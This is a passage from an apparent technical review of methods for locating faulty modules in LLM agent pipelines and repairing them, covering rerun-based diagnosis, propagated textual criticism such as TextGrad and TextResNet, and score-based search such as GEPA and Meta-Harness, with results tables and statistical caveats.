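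Frozen repair correctly located the fault at the second hop, while regeneration placed it at the first and an LLM judge placed it at the third. The records don't show why, but the design suggests an explanation for the difference between frozen repair and regeneration. When frozen repair tested the first hop, the corrupted result of the second was still in place, so the answer stayed wrong. Regeneration from the first hop made the agent repeat the second search with clean documents. This removed the planted fault, so regeneration wrongly identified the first hop as its source.

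*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this as a general problem with rerunning from a chosen step. Suppose the reader in the running example uses the leave policy correctly in half of its attempts. Rerunning from the retriever rescues half the runs, because the reader runs again too. Rerunning from the reader also rescues half, and rerunning from the checker rescues none. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step from which a rerun still makes a reliable difference, which here is the reader. The regeneration order used by Pothuru and colleagues instead stops at the earliest step that works.

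Their results fit this account. When the planted fault was a single false fact, regeneration found it in 92% of first-hop failures but only 14% of second-hop failures. Frozen repair found it in 88% at the first hop and 59% at the second, and the judge found it in 43% and 49%. The 51 second-hop failures were too few to show that frozen repair was better than the judge there.

Frozen repair has the reverse weakness. Correcting a bad first search leaves in place the results of any misguided query that followed from it, so the answer may stay wrong and a later repair may get the credit. With more visible faults, such as empty or irrelevant search results, the judge and frozen repair located only 0.25 to 0.48 of the failures at the second hop (36 failures) and third hop (21 failures). Choosing one of the three hops at random would be right about a third of the time. All the methods had the reference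 answer.

### Changing the input instead of the step

Another kind of experiment changes the input and checks which modules' outputs change. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) uses this method to assign blame without a judge or known correct answers. Each module has rules for how its output may change when the input does. For example, adding fog to a photograph may make an object detector miss a signal, but it should not make it detect new objects.

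SETA runs the system on an original input and an altered one, and compares every module's two outputs. The test fails if any module breaks its rules. The method then calculates how often each of the $m$ modules did so, and converts the results into shares of blame:

$$F_i = \frac{\text{failed tests in which module } i \text{ broke a rule}}{\text{all failed tests}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{F_i}{F_1 + \dots + F_m}$$

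In the running example, we could rephrase the question about parental leave and require the retriever to return the same passages and the reader to give the same figure. Suppose ten rephrasings fail. In six, the retriever returns different passages and the reader's answer changes as a result. In the other four, only the reader's answer changes. The retriever has $F = 0.6$ and the reader $F = 1$, so the reader gets 62.5% of the blame, although it was the first to go wrong in only four cases. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores correlate with failure but do not establish its cause.

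The rules also test consistency, which isn't the same as correctness. A reader that always replied "not in the documents" would pass every test.

The SETA experiments covered three systems: a rail-inspection system made of an object detector and five image classifiers, a group of image classifiers that vote, and software that reads text in photographs. For the voting classifiers, SETA estimated each model's accuracy to within two points. It ranked a custom model last, though another was 0.16 points worse. The rail results are harder to interpret because the blame shares for changes in brightness add up to 1.05, and their total can't exceed 1.

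SETA suits pipelines like these, whose modules are deterministic and have outputs that are easy to compare. Most LLM modules have neither property. A reader module may word its answer to the same question differently from run to run, so a developer would first have to measure how much each module's output varies when its input is unchanged.

### Does a better diagnosis lead to a better repair?

Validating a diagnosis does not by itself repair the system. DoVer corrects a message in one run, so the system is unchanged for the next question. And patching the prompt of Yoon and Kim's router could make results worse, even though the diagnosis seems to have been right.

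In *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit the pipeline itself. Their system, FlowFixer, has an LLM write formal checks for each module, then compares the checks with the log. In the running example, the checks might require that the reader's reply isn't empty, that the reader runs after the retriever, and that any leave figure in the passages also appears in the reply. The parental-leave run fails the third check. FlowFixer locates the fault in the module that fails many checks and comes early enough to explain later problems.

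An LLM then picks the cause from 16 options, such as a poor prompt or a missing check on the input. Each cause maps to one of seven repair strategies, which the LLM follows when it writes an edit. Before running the new version, FlowFixer checks for structural errors, mismatches with the task or the diagnosis, and changes that are too large or too small. In one case, it inserted a module to validate questions but left the next module connected to the old input. The check rejected that version, and the second attempt connected the modules correctly. Of the versions the check rejected, 99.7% would have failed, and it caught 84.6% of all failing versions.

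FlowFixer, using GPT-5.2, repaired 71.3% of 443 failures from three commercial workflow platforms. The next best method, ReCreate, repaired 59.4%. FlowFixer also named the right module in 84.4% of cases, compared with 79.6% for DoVer. To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | Right module | Right cause, given the right module | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
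| Complete system | 84.4% | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Without repair strategies | 78.9% | 70.4% | 60.2% |
| Without feedback from failed repairs | 77.7% | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Without the list of causes | 80.2% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| Without lessons from earlier cases | 62.5% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Without formal checks | 59.8% | 58.3% | 47.0% |

Removing the list of causes barely affected the choice of module, but repairs fell by nearly 18 points. Knowing why a module failed therefore seems to matter a great deal, even when it is clear which module failed. This is relevant to JUDGEFLOW, which gives its optimiser the location to edit but not the reason for the failure.

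This evidence is confounded, though, because the list also determines the repair strategy, so removing it weakens the repair as well as the diagnosis. A better test would keep the repair method fixed and give it human diagnoses in some cases and random ones in others. Across the other methods, better diagnosis is only loosely related to better repair. Scope diagnosed failures slightly better than ReCreate did but repaired 52.9% of them, 6.5 percentage points less than ReCreate.

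Two further points make the 71.3% less impressive. FlowFixer falls below ReCreate when it can't use lessons from earlier cases, and the paper doesn't say whether those lessons could come from earlier repetitions of the same case. The paper also counts a repair as successful if the new version works on the inputs that had failed. Without held-out cases, we can't tell whether the edit helps with other questions or breaks ones that used to work.

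### What limits these experiments

Reruns use a lot of compute. DoVer needs about 12 partial reruns to investigate one failed GAIA task, with four attempts per task and three reruns for each. For false facts at the second hop, Pothuru and colleagues used about 4,000 tokens per correct diagnosis with the judge, 5,800 with frozen repair and 29,400 with regeneration. Developers also have to add a way to save and restore the system's state. For the maths agents, this took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

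Restoring a state exactly is difficult, and errors can be easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. The test involved no LLM and the final outcomes never changed, so the effect on real diagnoses is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed rerun methods, including DoVer, and found no reported measurement of how faithfully any of them reproduced the original run. Shah adds that models hosted by outside companies can give different outputs even on their most predictable setting. *Replay Fidelity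 in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) recognises that a faithful reconstruction doesn't by itself show that a repair is useful.

Rerunning a pipeline can repeat actions such as emailing a customer or issuing a refund, and restoring the log doesn't undo them. Shah therefore uses simulated tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. When a system can't be rerun, *CausalFlow* (2026) has an LLM predict what would have happened, so the test again depends on an LLM's judgment.

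A correction can also be too strong. Suppose we correct the checker by having it replace the reader's false reply with the right number of days. The run succeeds, but only because we supplied the answer, and the same correction would have worked at any earlier step. *AgenTracer* (2025), which replaces agents' actions with guidance from an oracle, has to guard against this. So does DoVer, because the LLM that writes its edits sees the correct answer, and the only safeguard is an instruction not to reveal it. Canale and Soulis reduce the risk by limiting the correction to a single action and removing free-text fields, such as the reason for a refund, that a model could use to pass the agent a plan.

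## Passing criticism backwards from module to module

A judge that reads a whole log may have to find one bad step among hundreds. The main alternative divides the work among several critics. The first comments on the final output, the next turns that comment into advice for the previous module, and so on back to the start. No critic has to read the whole log, and each module gets instructions instead of a rank. But most critics rely on what another critic wrote, so a critic's mistake near the end of the pipeline can distort the advice for every earlier module.

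### How TextGrad works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced this arrangement for whole pipelines with TextGrad in June 2024. Each round has three stages:

1. **Forward pass.** The pipeline answers a question, and the program records each piece of text and the texts that went into it.
2. **Backward pass.** An LLM criticises the final output. For each text that fed into the output, another call asks how to improve that text in light of the criticism. The process repeats until it reaches the prompts.
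3. **Update.** An LLM rewrites each prompt to take account of its criticism.

If $v$ is a prompt or an output, its criticism $c_v$ is

$$c_v = \bigcup_{w \in \text{next}(v)} \text{Critic}(v, w, c_w)$$

where $\text{next}(v)$ contains every text produced directly from $v$. The union sign means that the program collects the comments instead of adding numbers. A prompt used on several questions collects comments from all of them.

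In the parental-leave run, the first critic might write that the employee should have received the number of days. The later critics could then produce this advice:

| Text under review | Possible advice |
|---|---|
| Checker's prompt | Search the passages before approving a reply that says the answer is missing |
| Reader's reply | State the number of days |
| Reader's prompt | Quote the relevant sentence before answering |
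| Retrieved passages | Make the leave entitlement easier to find |

The advice on the two prompts is useful. The last item is a mistake, because the passages already contained the answer. The paper's example prompt tells the critic to explain how to improve the text, which assumes that the text needs improving.

A retriever often has no prompt to rewrite. *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025) extends the method to such modules by passing the criticism through them to their inputs. If the retriever has only one input, a search query, the criticism passes to the query unchanged. If it has several, an LLM works out which part of the criticism concerns each input.

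TextGrad's first prompt experiments used GPT-4o to criticise the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on a counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. After each round, the system kept the new prompt only if it improved performance on validation questions. Each experiment had one prompt and one answering module, so the results don't show that criticism stays useful as it passes between modules.

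### What each critic needs to see

Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems*, identified a gap in the formula. The critic of $v$ sees $v$, the output $w$ and the criticism of $w$, but not the other inputs that helped to produce $w$. In the running example, the critic of the reader's prompt would see the prompt and the false reply without the passages. It couldn't tell whether the reader had overlooked the leave policy or never received it. Their method, semantic backpropagation, shows the critic all the inputs:

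$$c_v = \bigcup_{w \in \text{next}(v)} \text{Critic}(v, \text{inputs}(w), w, c_w)$$

They tested the change on a six-prompt pipeline that judges whether political statements are lies. Five modules each analyse one attribute, such as the speaker's party, and the sixth gives the verdict.

| Version | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Failed examples without criticism | 66.0% | 2.8 |
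| Criticism written without the other inputs | 63.2% | 4.1 |
| No validation check | 49.2% | 5.0 |

Showing the other inputs seems to help, but the 8-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. The evidence that criticism helps at all is even weaker, since the optimiser scored 66.0% when it saw only failed examples and no criticism. The only clear result is that the score fell 22 points without the validation check, which discards new prompts that do worse. The criticism often led to harmful edits, and the method depended on the validation score to remove them.

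### Was it the module or its input?

Even a critic that sees all the inputs must decide whether the module made a mistake or received bad material. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, call the failure to separate these attribution ambiguity. Some errors come from a module's own prompt and others from its input. Attribution is ambiguous when the criticism mixes the two, so that the optimiser can't tell which to correct. They describe three results:

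- **Signal blockage:** The advice that reaches the faulty module is too vague to help it.
- **Downstream over-correction:** A later module receives instructions to fix an error in its input, although it handled that input correctly.
- **Upstream pollution:** An earlier module that worked correctly receives blame for a later mistake, like the retriever in the table above.

TextResNet requires the critic to divide its advice into two sections, "local" for the module itself and "upstream" for the modules that supplied its input. If the module alone is at fault, the upstream section contains only a stop signal, so earlier modules receive no criticism. If the input is at fault, the local section stays empty. The prompt also instructs the critic not to blame a module for lacking facts it never received.

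In the parental-leave run, the checker's critic should fill in both sections, because the checker approved the reader's false reply. The reader's critic should then give local advice and send a stop signal, which protects the retriever from criticism. This order is risky because if the checker's critic decided that the checker alone was at fault, its stop signal would keep criticism from reaching the reader.

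TextResNet also has modules add their outputs to a shared record instead of overwriting earlier text, so the evidence remains available. It counts how often each module receives local advice and usually edits the one with the highest count, much as JUDGEFLOW pools blame over many failures.

Four annotators labelled the criticism from 50 optimisation runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents:

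| Type of message | TextGrad | TextResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Signal blockage | about 35% | about 5% |
| Downstream over-correction | about 25% | about 7% |
| Upstream pollution | about 15% | about 3% |
| Specific advice to the right module | about 25% | about 85% |

The annotators agreed on all but one case before discussion. They could probably recognise TextResNet's messages from the two-part format, which might have influenced their labels.

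One of the examples also shows that specific advice doesn't always generalize. The pipeline had named the wrong Chevrolet engine. By the time TextGrad's advice reached the retriever, it had become the vague "Improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types", while TextResNet recommended searching for "Chevrolet Big Block heavy-duty engine". But "Big Block" was the correct answer, so this search would help with only that question. TextResNet relies on its prompt-rewriting LLM to turn such advice into a general rule.

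In another test, Huang and colleagues shuffled the first module's outputs so that later modules received material meant for other questions. The critic of the last module correctly blamed its input 96% of the time. However, a critic that always blamed the input would score 100%, so a full test would also include cases in which the input was correct and the module failed.

The researchers then added TextResNet's parts to TextGrad one at a time. The HotpotQA score measures how closely an answer's words match the reference.

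| Version | HotpotQA | BigCodeBench (programming tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline without optimisation | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| With the shared record | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| With separate local and upstream advice | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| With stop signals and routing | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| With the choice of module based on local advice | 46.2 | 37.9 |

The HotpotQA pipeline scored nine points lower with TextGrad than with no optimisation. Separating and routing the criticism recovered 5.6 points, and using the counts to choose a module added another 8.5. The 8.5-point gain also depends on the separation, because the counts include only local advice. On BigCodeBench, the total improvement over TextGrad is equivalent to about one and a half of the 70 test tasks.

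### Why criticism grows or turns generic

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, argue that long chains create a problem even when every critic is reasonably good. Each rewriting loses some information about the necessary correction. If a share $\alpha$ survives each handoff, a message of $B$ tokens that has passed through $k$ handoffs carries at most

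$$I \leq \kappa B \alpha^k$$

where $\kappa$ is the amount of useful information a token can carry. With $\alpha = 0.8$, about 11% of the limit remains after ten handoffs. Critics can compensate by writing more, but the message would then have to be about nine times as long. Chen and colleagues call this growth an exploding textual gradient. If the system shortens the messages instead, the gradient vanishes. "Change `>=` to `>` in the loop condition" might become "improve the algorithm", which gives the optimiser nothing definite to change.

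They tested this on a programming pipeline with four modules, which they extended in steps to 20 by adding modules that did minor work such as reformatting code and improving documentation. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000. With summaries to limit its length, the share of modules that improved after receiving feedback fell from 36% to 5%. These results support the account, although a real pipeline with 20 different jobs might behave differently from one padded with near-copies.

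Their alternative, Textual Equilibrium Propagation (TEP), avoids sending criticism through the chain. In the free phase, each module has its own critic, which scores the output for qualities such as completeness, consistency and use of the input. The module revises its work until the scores settle or it has made 20 attempts. In the nudged phase, the system slightly edits each module's prompt to favour the goal of the whole task, and the critics compare the new outputs with the old ones. An LLM combines the feedback from both phases into a prompt edit, which the system keeps only if validation performance does not fall.

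The reader's critic could catch the mistake in the parental-leave run because it sees both the passages and the reply. It would have more trouble catching an error if the retriever returned last year's policy, because the reader could repeat the old figure accurately and get a high score for a wrong answer.

Removing the nudged phase lowered TEP's score on HotpotQA from 48.7 to 22.3, well below the 33.9 of the pipeline without optimisation. High marks from separate critics therefore did not produce a good system. Removing the free phase instead lowered the score to 36.8. In the deepened programming pipeline, TEP's share of useful updates fell only from 37% to 33%, and its feedback stayed roughly the same length.

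The TextResNet and TEP papers share two authors and report identical figures for TextGrad and the other baselines. Their evidence that TextGrad damages the HotpotQA pipeline should therefore count as a single result. Both papers also include MIPRO, which searches for better prompts using scores but no criticism. It reached 44.9 on HotpotQA, only 1.3 points below TextResNet and 3.8 below TEP.

### Does criticism behave like a gradient?

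Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested predictions that should hold if criticism works like a gradient. They optimised a single prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: expert science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
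| Working backwards in stages should help | Compare separate comments on the answers and the prompt with one call that rewrites the prompt directly | The stages helped significantly in one of six comparisons |
| Wrong training answers should do serious harm | Replace the reference answers with wrong ones | No significant loss in any of 12 comparisons |
| Long training on a few questions should cause overfitting | Go through 30 training questions ten times | Accuracy on those questions was about the same after the first pass and the tenth |
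| Training on wrong answers should teach the model to give them | Use the same wrong answers in all ten passes | The model did not learn them |

The second result is the most surprising because, in ordinary gradient descent, a wrong answer pushes the weights in the wrong direction. The researchers replaced each science answer with the next option on the list and added a random number to each arithmetic answer. Removing the answers altogether reduced accuracy on the logic puzzles when the system accepted every new prompt, but caused no significant loss elsewhere.

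Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly learns general advice about approaching a task, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit. It can learn this even from a wrong reference answer. If the reference answer for parental leave were out of date, the critic would object to the reader's figure for the wrong reason, but might still suggest quoting the relevant sentence, which would help with other questions.

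Asking an LLM to improve the prompt without showing it any examples also raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic tasks. Criticism based on examples did better on arithmetic, so the examples helped, though not in the way a gradient would.

One prompt improved the results by giving false advice. The correct answer to the logic puzzles is occasionally "unknown", but Claude gave that answer far too often. An LLM critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite solution. The next critic extended this claim to all the puzzles, and the prompt eventually told Claude never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy rose because "unknown" was usually wrong. When the critics used the true answers, the prompts gave more accurate but softer advice, which Claude often failed to follow.

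Half of the comparisons in the first two rows had only five trials per version, and would have detected a large effect only about 12% of the time. The other half had 30 trials per version and a 79% chance of detecting one, so the finding on wrong answers rests mainly on those. The experiments cast doubt on the idea that criticism points in a precise direction, but they used one prompt at a time, so they don't measure whether critics can pass blame correctly between modules.

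If most of the benefit comes from general advice, sending it to the right module may matter less than the gradient analogy implies. An instruction to check the evidence could help both the reader and the checker, though it would not help a retriever that searched the wrong folder.

### Comparing a chain of critics with one reader

*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) reports the most direct measurements. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, gives one LLM the relevant record of the run, formatted like a computer program, and gets all the changes in a single call. TextGrad needs up to one call for each link between texts, plus the calls that rewrite the prompts. On the counting task from TextGrad's experiments, OptoPrime scored 89.4% in 56 minutes and TextGrad scored 89.2% in 143 minutes. On a word-sorting task, OptoPrime scored 71.6% and TextGrad 72.0%, and OptoPrime again took about 40% as long as TextGrad.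 Accuracy was similar on most other tasks, although OptoPrime did better on a set of science questions.

These tasks had very short chains, so they don't show which arrangement works better with many modules. Wang and colleagues got the opposite ranking on a pipeline with three prompts, where semantic backpropagation scored 93.2% on GSM8K and OptoPrime scored 83.9%. However, their own run of OptoPrime on a collection of language tasks scored 42.3%, while OptoPrime's developers had reported 75.8%. They could not reproduce the higher score because some implementation details were missing. Differences in implementation can therefore be larger than any advantage of one arrangement over the other.

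Both arrangements have a problem with long contexts. The record OptoPrime reads grows in proportion to the depth of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues count this as a weakness, though their first objection is that the record doesn't indicate how each module could improve, so the optimiser has to work that out. A chain of critics starts with shorter prompts, but measurements by Chen and colleagues show that the criticism itself can grow quickly. No experiment covered here compares the two on the same deep pipeline.

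None of these papers tests both arrangements on failures with known causes, so any comparison of how often they blame the wrong module also rests on reasoning so far. In a chain, one bad handoff can mislead the critics of all earlier modules. If 85% of messages were sound, as in the TextResNet annotations, and errors were independent, all four handoffs in a five-module pipeline would be sound 52% of the time. Errors in stop signals also compound. If each critic wrongly stopped valid criticism 10% of the time, only 35% of it would reach a module ten handoffs back. A judge that reads the whole log can compare the modules directly, but it may overlook an early mistake if the log is long.

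A single judge also seems better able to propose changes to the pipeline's structure. Suppose the checker correctly rejects a bad reply, but nothing sends the question back to the reader module for another attempt. The fault is a missing link, which has no natural place in criticism passed only along existing links. The critics would probably tell the reader module to be more careful instead. Semantic backpropagation, TextResNet and TEP keep the structure fixed in their experiments, while JUDGEFLOW can add or remove blocks.

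This limit comes from the design of these methods and may not be permanent. Wang and colleagues mention another method that passes criticism backwards and can also add, remove or reorder agents, though only in pipelines that form a single chain. A method that reads the whole run may still be unable to change the pipeline's structure. OptoPrime, for example, can rewrite code as well as prompts, but only in the parts a developer has marked as editable.

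## Diagnosis compared with search on a score alone

An optimiser can also improve a pipeline without diagnosing why it failed. It tries an edit, measures the score, keeps the edit if the score rises, and tries another. MIPRO works roughly this way, and on HotpotQA it did almost as well as TextResNet. A diagnosis requires extra LLM calls and may be wrong, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to good edits in fewer trials or to edits that a search on the score alone would miss.

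### What a search learns from one trial

AFlow, which JUDGEFLOW beat by 3.5 points on average, organises its trials as a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. The search selects a node, an LLM edits that workflow, and the new version answers a set of validation questions and becomes a new node. The tree also records which earlier edits to a workflow helped and which didn't, so the LLM can use those records when the search returns to that workflow. In any round the search can go back to a blank template, which keeps it from getting stuck refining one mediocre design. *A²Flow* (2025) reports that AFlow searches faster because it builds workflows from operators, as JUDGEFLOW does, instead of individual LLM calls. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search of at most 20 rounds costs about $44.

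In the running example, a search on the score alone might find that the score rises from 73% to 76% when a review step is added after the reader. The increase doesn't show whether the review caught false replies or the reader was lucky with this batch of questions.

*Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes AFlow as using execution feedback as well as scores, so JUDGEFLOW's lead over AFlow doesn't measure the benefit of looking at runs over using scores alone. *FlowScout* (2026) uses the same kind of tree, and each of its nodes stores the workflow's average score and written feedback from its runs. For instance, feedback that a module passed invalid arguments to a tool can lead to an edit of the prompt used to generate them.

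*HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) comes closer to searching on numbers alone. It decides which of a coding agent's nine optional features to switch on, such as a cache of tool results or a memory of earlier sessions. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, which predicts the pass rate of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the combination with the most expected improvement relative to the resources the trial would use. This approach, called Bayesian optimisation, suits searches that can run only a few trials. A full test on 89 tasks took about two hours, and the team's budget allowed at most ten or so a week, so HARBOR can try a combination on as few as eight tasks first. It also skips combinations that might do clearly worse than having every feature off.

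With every feature off, the agent passed 15 of the 89 tasks. Over four rounds of manual tuning, the best combination of features passed 17 and the last passed 12. The combination HARBOR chose, with two features on, also passed 17. The margin of error is about three tasks, so 17 isn't clearly better than 15.

Five of HARBOR's feature combinations went through the full test and passed 16.6 tasks on average. An optimiser using only the score would have picked the best one, which passed 19, even though neither of its two features had done anything during the run.

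Sengupta and Wang's agent also counts events, such as how often it retrieves a stored memory. These counts showed that in the manual rounds the agent had been saving memories but never retrieving any. Each task ran in a fresh container without the saved memories. The pass rate alone suggested that memory didn't help. The counters provided a crude diagnosis without an LLM judge.

### How many trials a diagnosis could save

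Suppose a pipeline has $M$ modules, exactly one is at fault, and an edit to that module repairs it with probability $p$. A search that picks a module at random picks the right one with probability $1/M$, so each trial succeeds with probability $p/M$. A search that follows a judge who is right with probability $a$ succeeds with probability $ap$. If the trials are independent, the average number needed for the first success is one divided by the chance of success:

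$$\text{random choice: } \frac{M}{p}, \qquad \text{with the judge: } \frac{1}{ap}$$

With five modules, $p = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, random choice takes 25 trials and the judge takes 10. The judge cuts the number of trials by a factor of $aM$, here 2.5. It does no better than random choice when $a = 1/M$, or 20% accuracy with five modules. With JUDGEFLOW's limit of three blocks, even a perfect judge could only cut the trials to a third. In a pipeline of 20 modules, a judge that was right a quarter of the time would cut them to a fifth.

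Below the break-even point, the judge slows the search down. If the judge never identifies the faulty module ($a = 0$), an optimiser that edits only the modules the judge selects will never fix the fault.

The saving depends heavily on the independence assumption, which implies that the judge gives a fresh verdict before every trial. Real judges often repeat their mistakes. Suppose the 50% judge never changes its verdict on a given fault. If the verdict is right, the repair takes five trials on average. If it is wrong, the optimiser will never repair the fault unless it stops following the judge at some point. It could, for example, edit the named module six times and then go through all five modules in turn. That takes about 19 trials on average, compared with 23 for going through the modules in turn from the start, so the saving falls from 15 trials to 4.

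The formula also assumes that the optimiser detects a successful edit and that a tenth attempt on the same prompt is as likely to succeed as the first. HARBOR's results show that detecting a successful edit is not always easy.

A diagnosis that also explains the fault can raise $p$ as well as $a$. If the explanation doubled $p$ to 0.4, choosing modules at random would take 12.5 trials, almost as few as with the judge that only names the module. The two effects should be considered separately, because JUDGEFLOW passes on the fault's location without the reason, while other methods pass on the reason without the location.

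Theoretical work on learning from language feedback usually measures regret, the total shortfall compared with making the best choice every time. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which concerns choosing among LLMs, informative feedback lowers the upper bound on regret by one unit per unit of information, and misleading feedback raises it by at most one unit. The damage is limited because the language adjusts a standard search that keeps learning from its trials, whereas the optimiser with $a = 0$ has no such fallback.

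Two other results are less encouraging. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound on regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for learning directly from scores. This is only an upper bound under weak assumptions about the feedback, and a stronger assumption reduces it to $\sqrt{T}$. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) shows that without some structure in the feedback, regret can still grow with the square root of the number of plausible responses. Neither result concerns pipelines of modules, so neither can be used to estimate $a$ or $p$.

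### GEPA explains failures but doesn't choose the module

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, rely entirely on the second effect. Their optimiser edits the prompts of a pipeline, and it takes the modules in rotation instead of asking a judge which one to blame. Each round has four steps:

1. Select an existing version of the pipeline and the next module in the rotation.
2. Run the pipeline on a small batch of training questions and record the logs.
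3. Have an LLM read the module's prompt, the logs, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error, and rewrite the prompt.
4. If the new version scores higher on the batch, test it on the validation questions and add it to the pool.

One module in the GEPA paper's HotpotQA pipeline writes the query for a second search. Its original prompt told it only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version tells it to look for what the first search missed, advice that would be hard to derive from a score alone. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

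Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring runs more likely. They also included MIPROv2, a version of MIPRO. These are the results with Qwen3 8B on tests of question answering, instruction following, fact checking, privacy and mathematics:

| Benchmark | No optimisation | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
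|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on every benchmark except AIME. It used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark, mostly to validate candidates, while GRPO used 24,000. That is a large practical advantage, but it may not be due to GEPA learning from text while GRPO learns from scores. GEPA also edits prompts while GRPO edits weights, and prompts may be quicker to improve.

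MIPROv2 is a fairer comparison because it also edits prompts. However, GEPA has an unusual rule for choosing which version to build on. It finds the versions that score best on each validation question and draws the next starting point from among them, favouring those that lead on many questions. A version that is mediocre overall can still be chosen if it is the only one to solve certain questions.

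GEPA's lead over MIPROv2, a score-based search, disappears without this selection rule. On the first four benchmarks in the table, GEPA averages 61.3 and MIPROv2 averages 55.1. When Agrawal and colleagues kept GEPA's written feedback but always built on the version with the best overall score, its average fell to 54.9. Explanations and varied starting points may work well only together, but a cleaner test would keep the selection rule and hide the logs.

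With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.2 over the six benchmarks. TextGrad averaged 59.1, MIPROv2 58.7 and OptoPrime 56.3, so written criticism didn't consistently beat scores alone in that test either. TextGrad raised the HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 62.3 here, although it had made the HotpotQA pipeline worse in the TextResNet experiments. Because results vary this much between papers, differences of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better.

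### Taking the logs away

A more direct test is to run the same optimiser with and without access to the logs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this with a coding agent that rewrites the harness of another model. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can search a folder of the code, scores and logs from every earlier version. It decides which files to read, what went wrong and what to change, without a separate judge. In the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round, and one evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs.

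The ablation used text classification, with tasks such as predicting criminal charges from a description of a case. The figures are accuracies on the search set, the examples that guide the search:

| What the agent could see | Median version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and LLM-written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0 | 56.7 |

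Even the median version with full logs beat the best version without them. The gap is large, and the ablation changes little else, so this is the best evidence here that detailed records of failures help an optimiser. However, the versions within one search build on one another, so a median over many versions is weaker evidence than many independent searches would be.

The middle row weakens the case for diagnosing judges, because a summary resembles what a judge passes to an optimiser, and adding summaries did not improve results. Lee, Nair and colleagues suggest that summarising removed details the agent needed. Those summaries may not have been good diagnoses, and a judge that named the faulty module might have done better. But the agent may also use logs for purposes other than locating faults, such as learning what the questions and answers look like.

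An agent with access to the history can also compare edits, which a judge that reads one failed run at a time cannot do. In one search on programming tasks, the first two versions each combined a structural fix with changes to a prompt, and both did worse than before. The agent suspected the prompt changes they had in common, tested the structural fixes separately, and later tried a safer addition, which produced the best version of the search.

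Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EMHO*, tested logs and edit history separately. Their optimiser improves the harness of an agent that moves through simulated homes, where a failed episode gives little indication of which decision caused it. The scores are again from the search set. They fit a set of 30 episodes, which gives the last column:

| What the optimiser could see | Success rate | Episodes |
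|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, before any edits | 60.0% | 18 |
| Current harness and its score | 63.3% | 19 |
| Logs, but no edit history | 66.7% | 20 |
| Edit history, but no logs | 70.0% | 21 |
| Logs and edit history | 76.7% | 23 |

We would expect this order if both kinds of information helped, but the version without logs solved only two fewer episodes than the full version, and the score-only version only four fewer. Suppose the full version solved all 19 episodes that the score-only version solved, plus four others. If the two versions were equally good, one of them would still solve all four of the episodes on which they differed one time in eight by chance.

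Each of these scores is also the best of ten rounds on the same episodes, which can inflate it. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this inflation. If $K$ versions have measurement noise of size $s$, the winner's score exceeds its true value by at most $s\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ on average, which is about $2.1s$ for ten versions. All four variants could benefit equally, so the inflation doesn't obviously favour any of them. It does make gaps of one or two episodes even less reliable, and the EMHO ablation, though well designed, was already far too small.

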